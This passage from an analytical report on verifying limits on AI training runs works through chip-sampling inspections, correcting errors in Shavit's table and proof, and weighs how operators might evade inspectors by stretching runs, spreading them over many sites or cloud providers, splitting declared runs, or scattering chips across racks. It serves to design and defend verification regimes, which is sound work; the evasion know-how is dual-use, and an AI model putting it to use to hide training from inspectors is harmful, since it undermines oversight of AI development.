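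Shavit gives two reasons why the gap between H and 2H may be tolerable. Governments could set the legal limit at half the size that worries them. And scaling research suggests that a model's errors shrink at best logarithmically with computation, so a developer might gain little from a run less than twice the limit. The second reason is weaker if the limit is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, because a model might acquire that ability just past the limit. Inspectors who want to stop a run before it reaches the limit can apply the formula to a fraction of H and examine chips continuously.

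### Shavit's table, and an error in it

Shavit used his formula to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to catch training runs of various sizes. He assumed H100 chips, 30-day training runs, 30-day monitoring periods, an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days (f = 0.1), and a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM are language models that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google trained between 2020 and 2022. The other three rows are projections for larger models trained in the same way as Chinchilla. Numbers in brackets are recalculated from the formula where the result differs from his.

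| Size of run to detect | FLOP | Operator has 1,000 chips | Operator has 100,000 chips | Operator has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 243 (229) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76×10^23 | 132 (118) | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56×10^24 | 29 (10) | 2,980 (2,970) | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9×10^24 | 7 (no solution) | 771 (758) | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27×10^26 | – | 60 (45) | 6,020 (6,000) |
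| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3×10^28 | – | – | 58 (43) |

For the smaller runs, the number of chips inspectors must examine grows in proportion to the operator's stock. To catch a run of Chinchilla's size, they must examine a number of chips equal to about 13% of the stock every year, whether the operator has 1,000 chips or 10 million. Larger runs require fewer inspections. For a projected model of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the size of the reference run, Shavit gives 60 chips a year for an operator with 100,000.

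The numbers in the table match the rule of thumb, −ln(1 − p)/(φq), not the formula above the table. The two are nearly equal for a large stock of chips but differ in the 1,000-chip column, where the runs occupy large shares of the stock. A run of PaLM's size would occupy 988 of the 1,000 chips, and examining one chip at random would have a 94% chance of revealing it. For that run, the formula gives 0.83 chips a month, or about 10 a year, while the rule of thumb gives 2.45 a month, or about 29 a year. Shavit does not round up to whole chips, but inspectors would have to, so they would examine one chip a month for PaLM and ten for Chinchilla.

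The entry of 7 for Chinchilla-280B describes an impossible case, because completing that run in 30 days would take about 3,800 H100s and the operator has 1,000. The formula would require the logarithm of a negative number, but the rule of thumb still produces an answer. The 1,000 chips could complete the run in 115 days, but the table would need a different T to cover that.

None of these errors undermines Shavit's argument. Every printed number that differs from the formula is too high, so an inspector who followed the table would examine more chips than necessary and catch the operator slightly more often than planned. For the large stocks and small shares that a national or international inspectorate would face, the differences are mostly around 1% or less.

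### What makes the sample grow

The reference case is favourable to inspectors because it combines a very large run with a chip released in 2022. A run of the same size needs fewer chips if they are faster, so the involved share falls and inspectors must examine a larger sample. A lower limit or lower chip sensitivity also increases the sample needed. The next table changes one of these factors at a time, first for the facility of 200,000 chips and then for a national list of 10 million. Each cell gives the sample sizes for 90% and 99% detection.

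| Change | Facility of 200,000 chips | National list of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 6 / 12 | 357 / 714 |
| Chips three times as fast | 21 / 41 | 1,074 / 2,147 |
| Run ten times smaller (5×10^25 FLOP) | 71 / 141 | 3,580 / 7,160 |
| Chip sensitivity 50% instead of 100% | 14 / 27 | 716 / 1,431 |
| All three changes | 429 / 858 | about 21,500 / 43,000 |

On the national list, where the involved share is small, the changes multiply the number of inspections, so chips that are three times as fast require three times as many. By Shavit's figures, inspectors would examine 77,200 H100s a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, or about 232,000 chips if each were three times as fast. In the single facility, the increase is steeper at first because the involved share in the reference case is so large. Tripling chip speed there raises the sample for 90%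 detection from 6 to 21.

The last row is more realistic for a long-term treaty. Chips keep getting faster, and more efficient training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a government that wants to keep models below that level has to lower its computation limit over time. Shavit accepts that inspectors would then need to examine more and more chips, but he expects frontier runs to remain easy to catch because they grow along with the chips and the facilities.

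Inspectors need a smaller sample when developers use their chips less efficiently than the reference case assumes. If the run occupied the 114,000 chips that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, inspectors in the 200,000-chip facility would need to examine 3 chips for a 90% chance of detection and 6 for 99%.

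## Can an operator escape by spreading the run over more chips, more time or more sites?

The sample sizes above are for a run that uses 64,300 chips for 90 days in one facility. An operator could arrange the same computation differently, for example to reduce the share of chips involved, while keeping every chip on the declared inventory. By Shavit's calculations, this would help the operator very little as long as inspectors keep returning and sample all owners' chips as a single pool.

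### Fewer chips for longer

If the reference run lasts twice as long, it needs half as many chips. The share of chips involved falls from 32% to 16%, and a sample of six chips has only a 65% chance of detecting the run. But inspectors who visit every 90 days draw a second sample before the run ends.

Shavit works this out for a run that takes k times as long on 1/k of the chips. If inspectors examine s chips in each round, they examine ks chips during the run, and each has a φ/k chance of being involved, where φ is the involved share of the original run. The detection probability is

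p(k) = 1 − (1 − φ/k)^(ks)

assuming that every involved chip reveals its involvement. For the reference case, with one round every 90 days, it gives the following results:

| Involved chips | Length of run | Rounds | Detection with 6 chips a round | Detection with 8 chips a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,300 | 90 days | 1 | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| 32,150 | 180 days | 2 | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| 16,075 | 360 days | 4 | 86.6% | 93.2% |
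| 6,430 | 900 days | 10 | 85.9% | 92.7% |

Making the run last longer barely lowers the probability of detection, because inspectors still draw the same number of involved chips on average. When they sample six chips a round, that average is sφ, or about 1.9. The chance of drawing none rises from 9.8% toward a limit of e^(−sφ), or 14.5%, so the detection probability stays above 85%.

Shavit plotted the effect for involved shares of up to 20% and runs up to 100 times as long, and the detection probability fell by less than 5% in every case. At a share of 20%, it fell from 90% to 87% at worst. The loss in the reference case is slightly larger because its share is larger.

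Inspectors can remove the problem by calculating s from the rule of thumb, −ln(1 − p)/φ, instead of the exact formula. This makes e^(−sφ) equal to the chance of a miss they are willing to accept, so the guarantee holds for a run of any length. In the reference case, they would examine eight chips a round instead of six. Shavit's table of sample sizes already includes this margin.

Spreading a run over more time also has a drawback for the operator, because a later run with better chips, better software and more money can overtake it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a formula from Epoch AI to estimate how long a run can last before this happens. The estimate is about four and a half months at current rates of progress, and about two years under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. The treaty that creates the inspections would therefore also make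 slow runs more attractive. A reference run stretched to two years would need about 7,800 chips, and sampling six chips a round would still catch it 86% of the time.

### More chips for less time

An operator could spread the run over so many chips, each used so briefly, that many of them never log a snapshot. Shavit's Theorem 1 shows that this makes detection more likely.

Spreading a run over more chips for less time doesn't change the total number of snapshots, which depends only on total chip time. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the reference run produces about 579,000 snapshots. That is an average of nine on each of its 64,300 chips, though inspectors need only one per chip. If a state with 10 million chips ran the same computation on 643,000 of them for nine days, 59% of those chips, or about 380,000, would hold a snapshot, compared with 64,300 in the reference run. Inspectors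 sampling the national list would then need 60 chips for a 90% chance of detection, down from 357.

To prove the general case, let u be the chance that a chip in the original run has an empty log, which is e^(−fT) for a run of T days. If the operator uses g times as many chips, each for 1/g of the time, the chance of an empty log becomes u^(1/g). The number of chips with evidence is then proportional to g(1 − u^(1/g)). This equals 1 − u for the original run, where g = 1, so Shavit has to show that it never falls as g grows.

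Shavit's proof contains a slip, but the theorem still holds. The slope of g(1 − u^(1/g)) with respect to g is 1 − x + x ln x, where x = u^(1/g) lies between 0 and 1. The printed version leaves out the logarithm, which makes the slope look more obviously positive than it is. The correct expression is also positive, because it decreases from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. Its derivative with respect to x is ln x, which is negative between those points.

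The theorem also covers a relay, in which one group of chips does the first half of the work and another group the second.

### Conditions for these results

Shavit assumes that inspectors examine the same number of chips in every round. If they inspected only once, at the end of a run that used a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, they would detect it just 18% of the time by sampling six chips.

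The records also have to last until the inspection. If the firmware deleted hashes after 30 days, the chips that ran the early part of a relay would look clean by the time inspectors arrived. Both results also fail if the operator can swap a sampled chip for a clean one before inspectors reach it.

### Several owners, one run

Shavit is more worried about owners who collude. Suppose a government orders ten firms, each with 200,000 chips, to lend 6,430 chips each to the reference run. Each firm then uses only 3.2% of its chips for the run. Examining six chips at one firm would be enough if the whole run were there, but in this case it gives inspectors only an 18% chance of finding the run. If the government leaves the audited firm out of the run, the inspectors have no chance, however many chips they examine.

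Shavit proposes that an international inspector treat all owners as one and draw the sample from a single list. The ten firms together have 2 million chips, and a sample of 71, or about seven per firm, catches the run 90% of the time. How the government divides the work among the firms doesn't matter, because the detection probability depends only on the total number of involved chips and the number of chips on the combined list.

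The disadvantage is that inspectors must examine chips at firms that nobody suspects and take many more samples than they would for a single facility. Shavit thinks this is probably feasible only for the largest runs. He estimates that, with 10 million chips worldwide, detecting runs of 10^25 FLOP or more would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Every state with a large stock of chips would also have to take part, which is a much bigger obstacle.

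The same reasoning applies to one owner with several sites, because developers already train across buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-center buildings. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it reached with the same number of chips in one. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system. An inspector who calculated each building's sample as if the whole run had to be inside that building would make the same mistake as one who audited a single firm.

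### Training over slow links

Those sites have very fast connections. Until recently, an operator could not have spread a run over hundreds of small sites with ordinary internet connections, because the chips exchange too much data. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and shares its proposed changes with all the others after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years this way over the internet.

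Newer methods, many of them based on an algorithm called DiLoCo, reduce the traffic. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, average the summaries, and continue training from the result.

The largest published run of this kind appears to be the one that produced Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection. A round consisted of 30 training steps, which took 20 minutes, and a 70-second exchange of updates, which the participants compressed more than 146-fold. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained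 in a data center on almost twice as much text.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also names Covenant-72B as the largest model its authors know of that was trained on decentralised infrastructure. By Rahman's count, training it took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the reference run. In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans for a much larger successor on the same network, but no result seems to have followed.

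Other groups have trained on hardware that chip sampling would not cover. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine with a graphics card held only one section of the model. The run was 63% as efficient as a data center with H100s, but by the usual estimate it used only about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

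### How far could this go?

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development. He built a simulator to test whether an operator could break a treaty by spreading a run over many small sites. He assumes the strictest proposal he knows of, a draft by Scher and colleagues that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The operator in his scenario uses only sites below that size, connected at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years.

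The simulator multiplies several estimates of lost efficiency. Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges of updates, which wastes 2–10% of the computation. Compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging updates from many sites usually wastes far more, leaving 15–90% of the computation useful, depending on model size and the number of copies. If one site is too small to hold the model and the operator divides it among several, compressing the data that passes between them adds a further loss.

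According to the simulator, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The larger run would also produce a worse model than its size suggests, because small sites limit the model's size, so the operator has to train a small model for far too long. Rahman estimates that a well-designed run in one data center could produce an equally good model with 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

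These numbers are uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters, but his scenarios use up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the operator has enough good training text, which may be optimistic at the largest sizes. However, Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times as much as Rahman's simulator originally assumed, with little loss of quality.

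The inefficiency of a spread-out run helps inspectors who sample chips, because the run needs more chips. Rahman's run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 75,000 H100s. If they were all on a national list of 10 million chips, inspectors would need to sample 305 for a 90% chance of catching the run. They would need 357 for the reference run, which uses five times as much compute but fewer chips because it works at peak speed. These sample sizes don't depend on how the chips are connected, because inspectors read the chips' logs.

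The main danger is that the chips will not be on the list. Under the draft treaty, owners would not have to register sites as small as those in Rahman's scenario. He therefore recommends registering individual chips, ideally with location checks, as well as clusters. He also wants owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Current proposals measure only computing speed, so a small site can hold a surprisingly large model if its chips have a lot of memory. He estimates that the memory rule would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by about half and force the operator to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

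More sites also mean more staff who might report the operator and more places for inspectors to visit at short notice. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since the data is encrypted and a site would use less bandwidth than many households could. Limiting bandwidth would work better in theory. At 10 megabits per second, the 10^25 FLOP run would cost $2.8 billion. But he considers such a limit politically unrealistic because it would have to apply to everyone's home connection. *The Closing Window* (2026) is slightly more open to enlisting internet providers, but says a competent operator might evade them and suggests intelligence agencies as an alternative. It adds that governments could require monitoring of smaller clusters, though this would be more intrusive.

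Ansari attributes to Mueller the more pessimistic view that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. Ansari takes this seriously and thinks large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. That would severely weaken satellite imaging and power monitoring, which depend on runs being in large buildings. Sampling depends instead on the list of chips, so the argument applies to it only if chips can no longer be tracked from the factory, or if ordinary consumer hardware becomes good enough for frontier training.

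### One run declared as several

An operator can also declare one run as several smaller ones. Suppose the limit is 2.5×10^26 FLOP, and the operator declares the reference run as four runs of 1.25×10^26 FLOP, each after the first starting from the previous run's final weights. Inspectors who traced a snapshot from the fourth run would find an accurate transcript of what looks like a legal run.

Shavit's rule about starting weights would expose this, because the fourth run starts from trained weights, which no public seed would produce. The operator would have to either forge the beginning of the transcript or declare the earlier runs, and declaring them would let inspectors add up the computation.

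The rule needs an exception for fine-tuning, because companies constantly adapt existing models. The exception is safe only if the new transcript includes the old one and the limit applies to their combined total. It is less clear what inspectors should do when a company starts from another developer's published model, because the company has no transcript for it.

The draft treaty that Rahman examines sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning and would monitor permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP using only runs too small to be monitored, an operator would need to chain together at least a thousand of them. But the fine-tuning limit, like any other, can be evaded if an operator can fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each round counts as a new start.

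The parts can also run at the same time. An operator could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep the work at each one under the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below the amount banks must report. No single company would see anything unusual, and according to the report, detection would probably be difficult unless the companies share information.

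Sampling might have an advantage here, although nobody appears to have tested it. Each part of such a run periodically receives updates from the others. If the operator's transcript for one cloud company leaves out these updates, inspectors who repeat the training from that transcript will not arrive at the same weights. To detect the omission, they would have to repeat a stretch that includes an exchange, since the steps between exchanges use only local data and would match perfectly. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, so any 30 consecutive steps would have included an exchange.

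## Should inspectors pick single chips, racks or whole clusters?

Drawing chips by serial number ignores how the 200,000 chips in the reference case are grouped into racks. An inspector who has opened one rack could read dozens of its chips for little more effort than one. The value of those extra readings depends on how the operator places a run. If examining a chip used in the run reliably reveals the run, inspectors do best to take one chip from each of many racks. Extra chips from the same rack help when single readings often fail.

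### How the chips are connected

In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, a rack holds 18 trays of four chips each. Fast links called NVLink connect all 72 chips, which makes the rack one interconnect domain, a group of chips whose links are much faster than the rest of the network. According to Nvidia, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with others in its rack, but typically only 100 gigabytes a second with chips in other racks, counting both directions. The links inside the rack are therefore about 18 times as fast. In earlier generations the domain ended at the server, which for the H100 usually means eight chips. The calculations below use the H100's speed but assume racks of 72 chips.

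Racks combine into larger blocks. Unofficial notes on Nvidia's design, *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture*, describe a "scalable unit" of eight racks, or 576 chips.

Google builds its facilities differently. A rack of its Ironwood TPUs holds 64 chips and forms a "cube" (Gupta and Krishnan, *From silicon to softmax*, 2025). Optical switches connect up to 144 cubes into a "superpod" of 9,216 chips, and the ordinary data-center network connects the superpods. The switches use mirrors to join optical fibers. In an earlier generation, the TPU v4, Google set these connections at the start of each job (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). The system can combine any cubes in the pool (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), so two racks that worked on the same model may be far apart.

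### Why a large run fills whole racks

Some groups of chips that train a model together exchange data once per training step, while others do so at every layer of the model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that two groups of the same size can take very different amounts of time to exchange data if only one fits inside a rack. This is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". If the experts are on different chips, every chip in the group has to send data to every other. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how software that ignores rack boundaries lets these groups spread over several racks without warning, and how its developers changed the placement to keep each group inside one.

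Scheduling programs, which assign jobs to machines, now routinely keep each job's chips together. Nvidia helped add a mode for its racks to Slurm, a widely used scheduler. By default, a job that fits in one rack waits until one rack has room for it, and a larger job gets the fewest racks that can hold it. Google's rule is stricter and gives any job with more than 64 TPUs one or more whole cubes, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

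Placed this way, the reference run would fill 893 of the facility's 2,778 racks and use four chips in another. Real placement is a little less tidy, because Nvidia suggests that users request 16 of the 18 trays in each rack so that the scheduler can still use a rack with one or two broken trays. The run would then use 64 chips in each of about 1,005 racks.

### What a second chip from the same rack is worth

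In cluster sampling, survey statisticians draw groups at random, such as schools, and then examine members of each group, such as pupils. Here the groups are racks. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike two members of the same group are. It is 0 if chips in the same rack are no more alike than chips from different racks, and 1 if chips in the same rack always give the same result.

To see what this does to a sample, count a chip as 1 if examining it reveals the run and as 0 if it does not, and let σ² be the variance of that number. The total for m unrelated chips has variance mσ². If the chips share a rack, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance becomes

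mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing m by it gives the number of separately drawn chips that would be equally informative.

If the run occupies whole racks and every reading is reliable, ρ is 1 and the design effect for 72 chips is 72, so reading a whole rack gives no more information than reading one chip. Six random chips catch the run with 90% probability. Reading all 72 chips in each of six random racks takes 432 readings and gives the same probability.

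Drawing bigger units doesn't help either. If the facility's chips were wired into 22 superpods of Google's size, the run would fill seven of them. Inspectors would need to draw six superpods to have more than a 90% chance of including at least one used by the run (five give 89%), and reading every chip in those six would take about 55,000 readings.

### When extra chips do help

Now suppose the chip sensitivity is 0.5 and failures to detect the run are independent from chip to chip. Testing one chip from an involved rack reveals the run half the time. Five chips all fail to reveal it only once in 32 times, so testing five reveals the run 97% of the time. Sampling six racks detects the run with 65% probability if inspectors test one chip per rack, and 89% if they test five.

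The correlation has fallen because two chips in an involved rack no longer always give the same result. In this example ρ is about 0.40 and the design effect for five chips is 2.6, so they are equivalent to 1.9 independently sampled chips. The exact figure for detection is 2.1. The design effect comes from the theory of estimating averages and is only a rough guide to the chance of at least one hit, but here it is close.

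Whether to read more chips or open more racks is then a question of cost. Let c_rack be the cost of getting access to one more rack and c_chip the cost of reading one more chip. With m chips per rack, the cost per rack is c_rack + m × c_chip. Multiplying this by the variance per chip, and leaving out the terms that don't contain m, gives

c_rack(1 − ρ)/m + m × c_chip × ρ

This is smallest when

m = √((c_rack/c_chip) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

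If opening a rack costs as much as reading ten chips, the formula gives 3.8 chips per rack. At ρ = 1 it gives zero, which in practice means one. The exact calculation for a 90% chance of detection comes out near the same place:

| Chips read per rack | Racks needed | Chips read in total | Cost, in chip readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 154 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 108 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 91 |
| 7 | 6 | 42 | 102 |
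| 72 | 6 | 432 | 492 |

Nobody has published the cost ratio. Trays seem a convenient unit to sample, since the four chips on each tray come out of the rack together. Sampling one tray from each of seven racks would give a 92% chance of detection.

Reading whole racks makes most sense for a run that has only just passed a legal limit. If the operator exceeds the limit by 1%, only 4.4% of the chips involved will have logged a snapshot after the run passed it. Inspectors who draw chips singly would then need to read 162 chips, nearly all in different racks. If they instead read all 504 chips in seven racks, they have a 93% chance of finding such a snapshot.

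These gains disappear when the failures have a common cause. If technicians disabled the logs on all 72 chips in the same undetectable way, the inspector would do better to check another rack or, preferably, use another method.

### Scattering the run

An operator who expects inspectors to check a few racks might spread a training run across many racks, using fewer chips in each. For example, the reference run could use six trays (24 chips) in each of about 2,680 racks instead of all 18 trays in each of 893 racks.

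This slows training, though how much depends on the model. A mixture-of-experts model whose groups need a full rack would have to send traffic within those groups over links 18 times as slow. A model whose groups fit on a few trays would slow down much less. On a cluster of over 9,600 GPUs, *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) measured how bandwidth fell as traffic spread over more "minipods" (blocks of servers). Bandwidth fell by up to 17% for operations involving a whole group of chips and by up to 70% for transfers between two chips. These figures are for network bandwidth, not training speed.

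*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) measured whole training jobs on clusters shared with other users. A 224-GPU job training a 70-billion-parameter model slowed by about 15% on average with standard placement, and by 5% when four servers sat behind each switch. The published plots omit combinations that showed no slowdown beyond 10%, so these are among the worse cases. An operator hiding a forbidden run might well accept a slowdown of this size.

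But scattering doesn't help against inspectors who take one chip from each of several random racks. The probability that each sampled chip is involved equals the average involved share across racks. With 893 racks full of involved chips, that is 893/2,778, and with 2,680 racks one-third full of them, it is about 2,680/2,778 × 1/3. Both are 32%. No arrangement of the same chips over equal-sized racks can push the chance of a miss above (1 − φ)^n, where n is the number of racks sampled and φ is the involved share of all chips. This is because the chance of a miss is the average, over all sets of n racks, of the product of their uninvolved shares, and Maclaurin's inequality caps that average at this value.

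Reading whole racks works even better when the run's chips are scattered. In the thin arrangement, 96% of racks contain involved chips, so inspectors who read every chip in one randomly chosen rack would detect the run with 96% probability if each reading were reliable.

An operator who scatters a training run across many racks can evade inspectors who take shortcuts. If inspectors always pull the top tray, the operator can keep the run off the top trays, so the position within the rack has to be random too. Inspecting only racks that draw as much power as training usually does would also miss a run that uses only a few chips in each rack. Where racks hold different numbers of chips, inspectors should draw each rack with a probability proportional to its number of chips, or the operator could concentrate the run in the fullest racks.

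### Dividing the list into strata

Inspectors can also divide the declared inventory into groups, called strata, and sample from each one. If the 200,000 chips are in four equal buildings, and the run fills one building and spills into a second, then sampling one chip from each building is certain to detect the run. Sampling four chips from the undivided list would detect it only 79% of the time. If the operator spreads the run evenly over the four buildings, both methods detect it 79% of the time. If inspectors sample each stratum in proportion to its size, stratifying never lowers the detection probability, apart from the effect of rounding to whole chips.

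Inspectors should sample different chip generations in proportion to their computing power, because a run needs fewer of the faster chips and sampling by chip count would give them too little weight. Suppose that 150,000 of the chips are H100s and 50,000 are three times as fast. The run would need 64,300 of the older chips or 21,400 of the newer ones, which is 43% of either group. Sampling five chips from each group gives at least a 91% chance of catching the run, however the operator divides it between the groups. Inspectors sampling from one undivided list would need 21 chips for a 90% chance of catching a run on the fast chips alone. Older chips that lack the security features for logging belong in a separate stratum, so that inspectors don't treat their empty logs as evidence that no run took place.

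Stratifying by tenant, the customer who rents the chips, would help inspectors concentrate on customers large enough to have done the run, but it is less reliable. The operator supplies the list of tenants. Chips also pass from one customer to the next with the old records still on them, so today's tenant may not be the one who used a chip two months ago. Inspectors could use tenancy to add chips to the sample, but it would be a mistake to use it to remove any.

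### Following a suspicious chip to its neighbours

When a sampled chip has a missing log or a snapshot that matches no transcript, the easiest next step is to examine the chips beside it. If ordinary faults wipe the log of one chip in a hundred, the chance that the other three chips in a four-chip tray have also lost theirs for unrelated reasons is one in a million. If all three logs are missing, the likely cause is either tampering or a shared fault, such as a bad firmware update. Snapshots of the same model on neighbouring chips would show that more than one chip took part in the run, and each further rack where they turn up raises the minimum estimate of its size.

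An inspector can easily find a chip's neighbours in an Nvidia rack. Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* explains that every chip in a rack reports the same identifying code, the "cluster UUID", and that a second code, the "clique ID", shows which chips the operator has grouped together within the rack. Nvidia designed both codes to help schedulers. The operator controls the machines that report them, so an inspector would want to check them against the serial numbers on the trays.

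It is harder to locate the other racks used in the same run. Slurm favors using the fewest racks but does not require them to be adjacent, and in Google's system the next cube in the row may have belonged to a different job. Inspectors would have to ask for the scheduler's records or sample more racks at random. With an involved share of 32%, random sampling would soon find another involved rack.

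### Can inspectors establish how a cluster was wired?

Inspectors can do all the sampling described above without knowing which chips worked together, but they would need to know this if the rules exempted small groups of chips. Shavit would like to exempt chips used for teaching and small research projects, perhaps by restricting their connections so that they could not join a large run. To check this afterwards, inspectors would have to establish how the operator had connected the chips, a problem he left outside his design.

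Establishing which chips have worked together is still largely unsolved. Inspecting the cables shows only the current connections. On Google's machines the optical connections change from job to job, and the operator holds the record of past settings. The H100 counters that Ansari describes include NVLink traffic, but a byte total does not identify the chip at the other end. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists, as a research question, how to produce signed proof of which chips belong to the same cluster, and notes that it is unclear how this would work for machines that mix different kinds of device.

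Several later proposals would fix the wiring in advance, so inspectors would not have to reconstruct how the chips were connected in the past. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests either building chips into fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links outside it, or setting an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, five of which include limits on bandwidth or on latency, the delay before data arrives.

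*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example using pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction between pods. Answering users' questions needs only about 85 kilobytes a second per pod, because text takes up so little space. Methods for training over slow links might cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) would slow even that training about a hundredfold while leaving room for text. Inspectors could check the limit by examining the equipment and installing cameras.

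The assumed 10,000-fold saving looks cautious next to Covenant-72B, whose compressed and infrequent updates cut its traffic about 4,400-fold. But the limit is awkward for honest operators, who would need occasional periods of fast access because loading the model into a pod would otherwise take about 75 days. Pods that produce images or video might also need a different arrangement. In the report, Scher and Thiergart also warn that the limit would not stop a developer from using the pods to generate training data, which may become a large part of the cost of a model.

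Inspectors could also record network traffic. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that log random samples of the traffic between servers, racks or pods. They think taps above the level of individual chips would be easier to install but might reveal less. A tap on the outside connections of a 72-chip rack would miss the traffic inside it, but would record the traffic between racks, which would show that they had worked together. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sits on the data center's link to the outside world. It could help show that a site was not working with others, but it would record nothing about the wiring within the site.

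*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an approach that doesn't require inspectors to know how the chips are wired together. A secure unit attached to each chip would keep a running total of the operations done by every chip that could have influenced the data on that chip. Storing the full history would be impractical, since 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to it every second. Inspectors could use the total from one sampled chip to learn how large a computation it had been part of, even if the operator had since rewired the building.

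## How do nuclear inspectors and buyers of electronic parts already sample?

IAEA inspectors routinely verify a state's nuclear material by measuring a random sample, and buyers of electronic parts test a few from each lot to judge whether the rest are genuine. Nuclear inspection is more like chip inspection because in both, the operator can plan around the inspectors.

### How the IAEA plans a sample

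Inspectors start from the operator's declared list and sort the items into strata of similar material in similar amounts. Cylinders of natural uranium would go into one stratum and cylinders of enriched uranium into another. They then set a goal amount, the smallest theft that the sample is designed to catch. This is usually one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for low-enriched uranium, the amount that contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. For chips, the equivalent is the smallest training run that inspectors want to be sure of catching.

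Inspectors then choose a detection probability. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the common levels. In the reference case, sampling one chip would meet the 20% level and sampling two would meet the 50% level. The IAEA's sample-size formula uses the chosen level and assumes that measuring a falsified item always exposes it. The IAEA warns that the probability inspectors achieve may be lower than the one they chose, because real instruments sometimes miss falsified items.

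Whether an instrument detects missing nuclear material depends on how much is gone. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of an item's contents are missing, partial defects, where some fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a little is missing. Quick instruments can detect gross defects, but bias defects require slow, precise measurements. Inspectors therefore often use a "nested" plan, which divides the sample among two or three methods to minimize the number of precise measurements.

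Inspectors judge an item defective when its reading differs from the declared value by more than three times the instrument's typical error, according to Bevill, Krieger and colleagues in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. An instrument with a typical error of 15% therefore has an even chance of detecting the theft of 45% of a cylinder's contents, and one with an error of 0.2% has an even chance of detecting the theft of 0.6%.

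### A worked example: spent fuel

*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical storage pool at a nuclear power plant. The pool holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 96 fuel pins containing about 2 kilograms of plutonium in total. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to remove 384 pins.

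The inspectors make 100 measurements, each on a different assembly. Twenty-five use a precise scanner that can detect a single missing pin. Sixty-five use a camera that detects the theft only if about 30% of the pins are gone, and ten use a simpler viewing device that detects only an empty assembly. The state can choose how thinly to spread the theft:

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Measurements able to expose the theft | Detection probability |
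|---|---|---|---|
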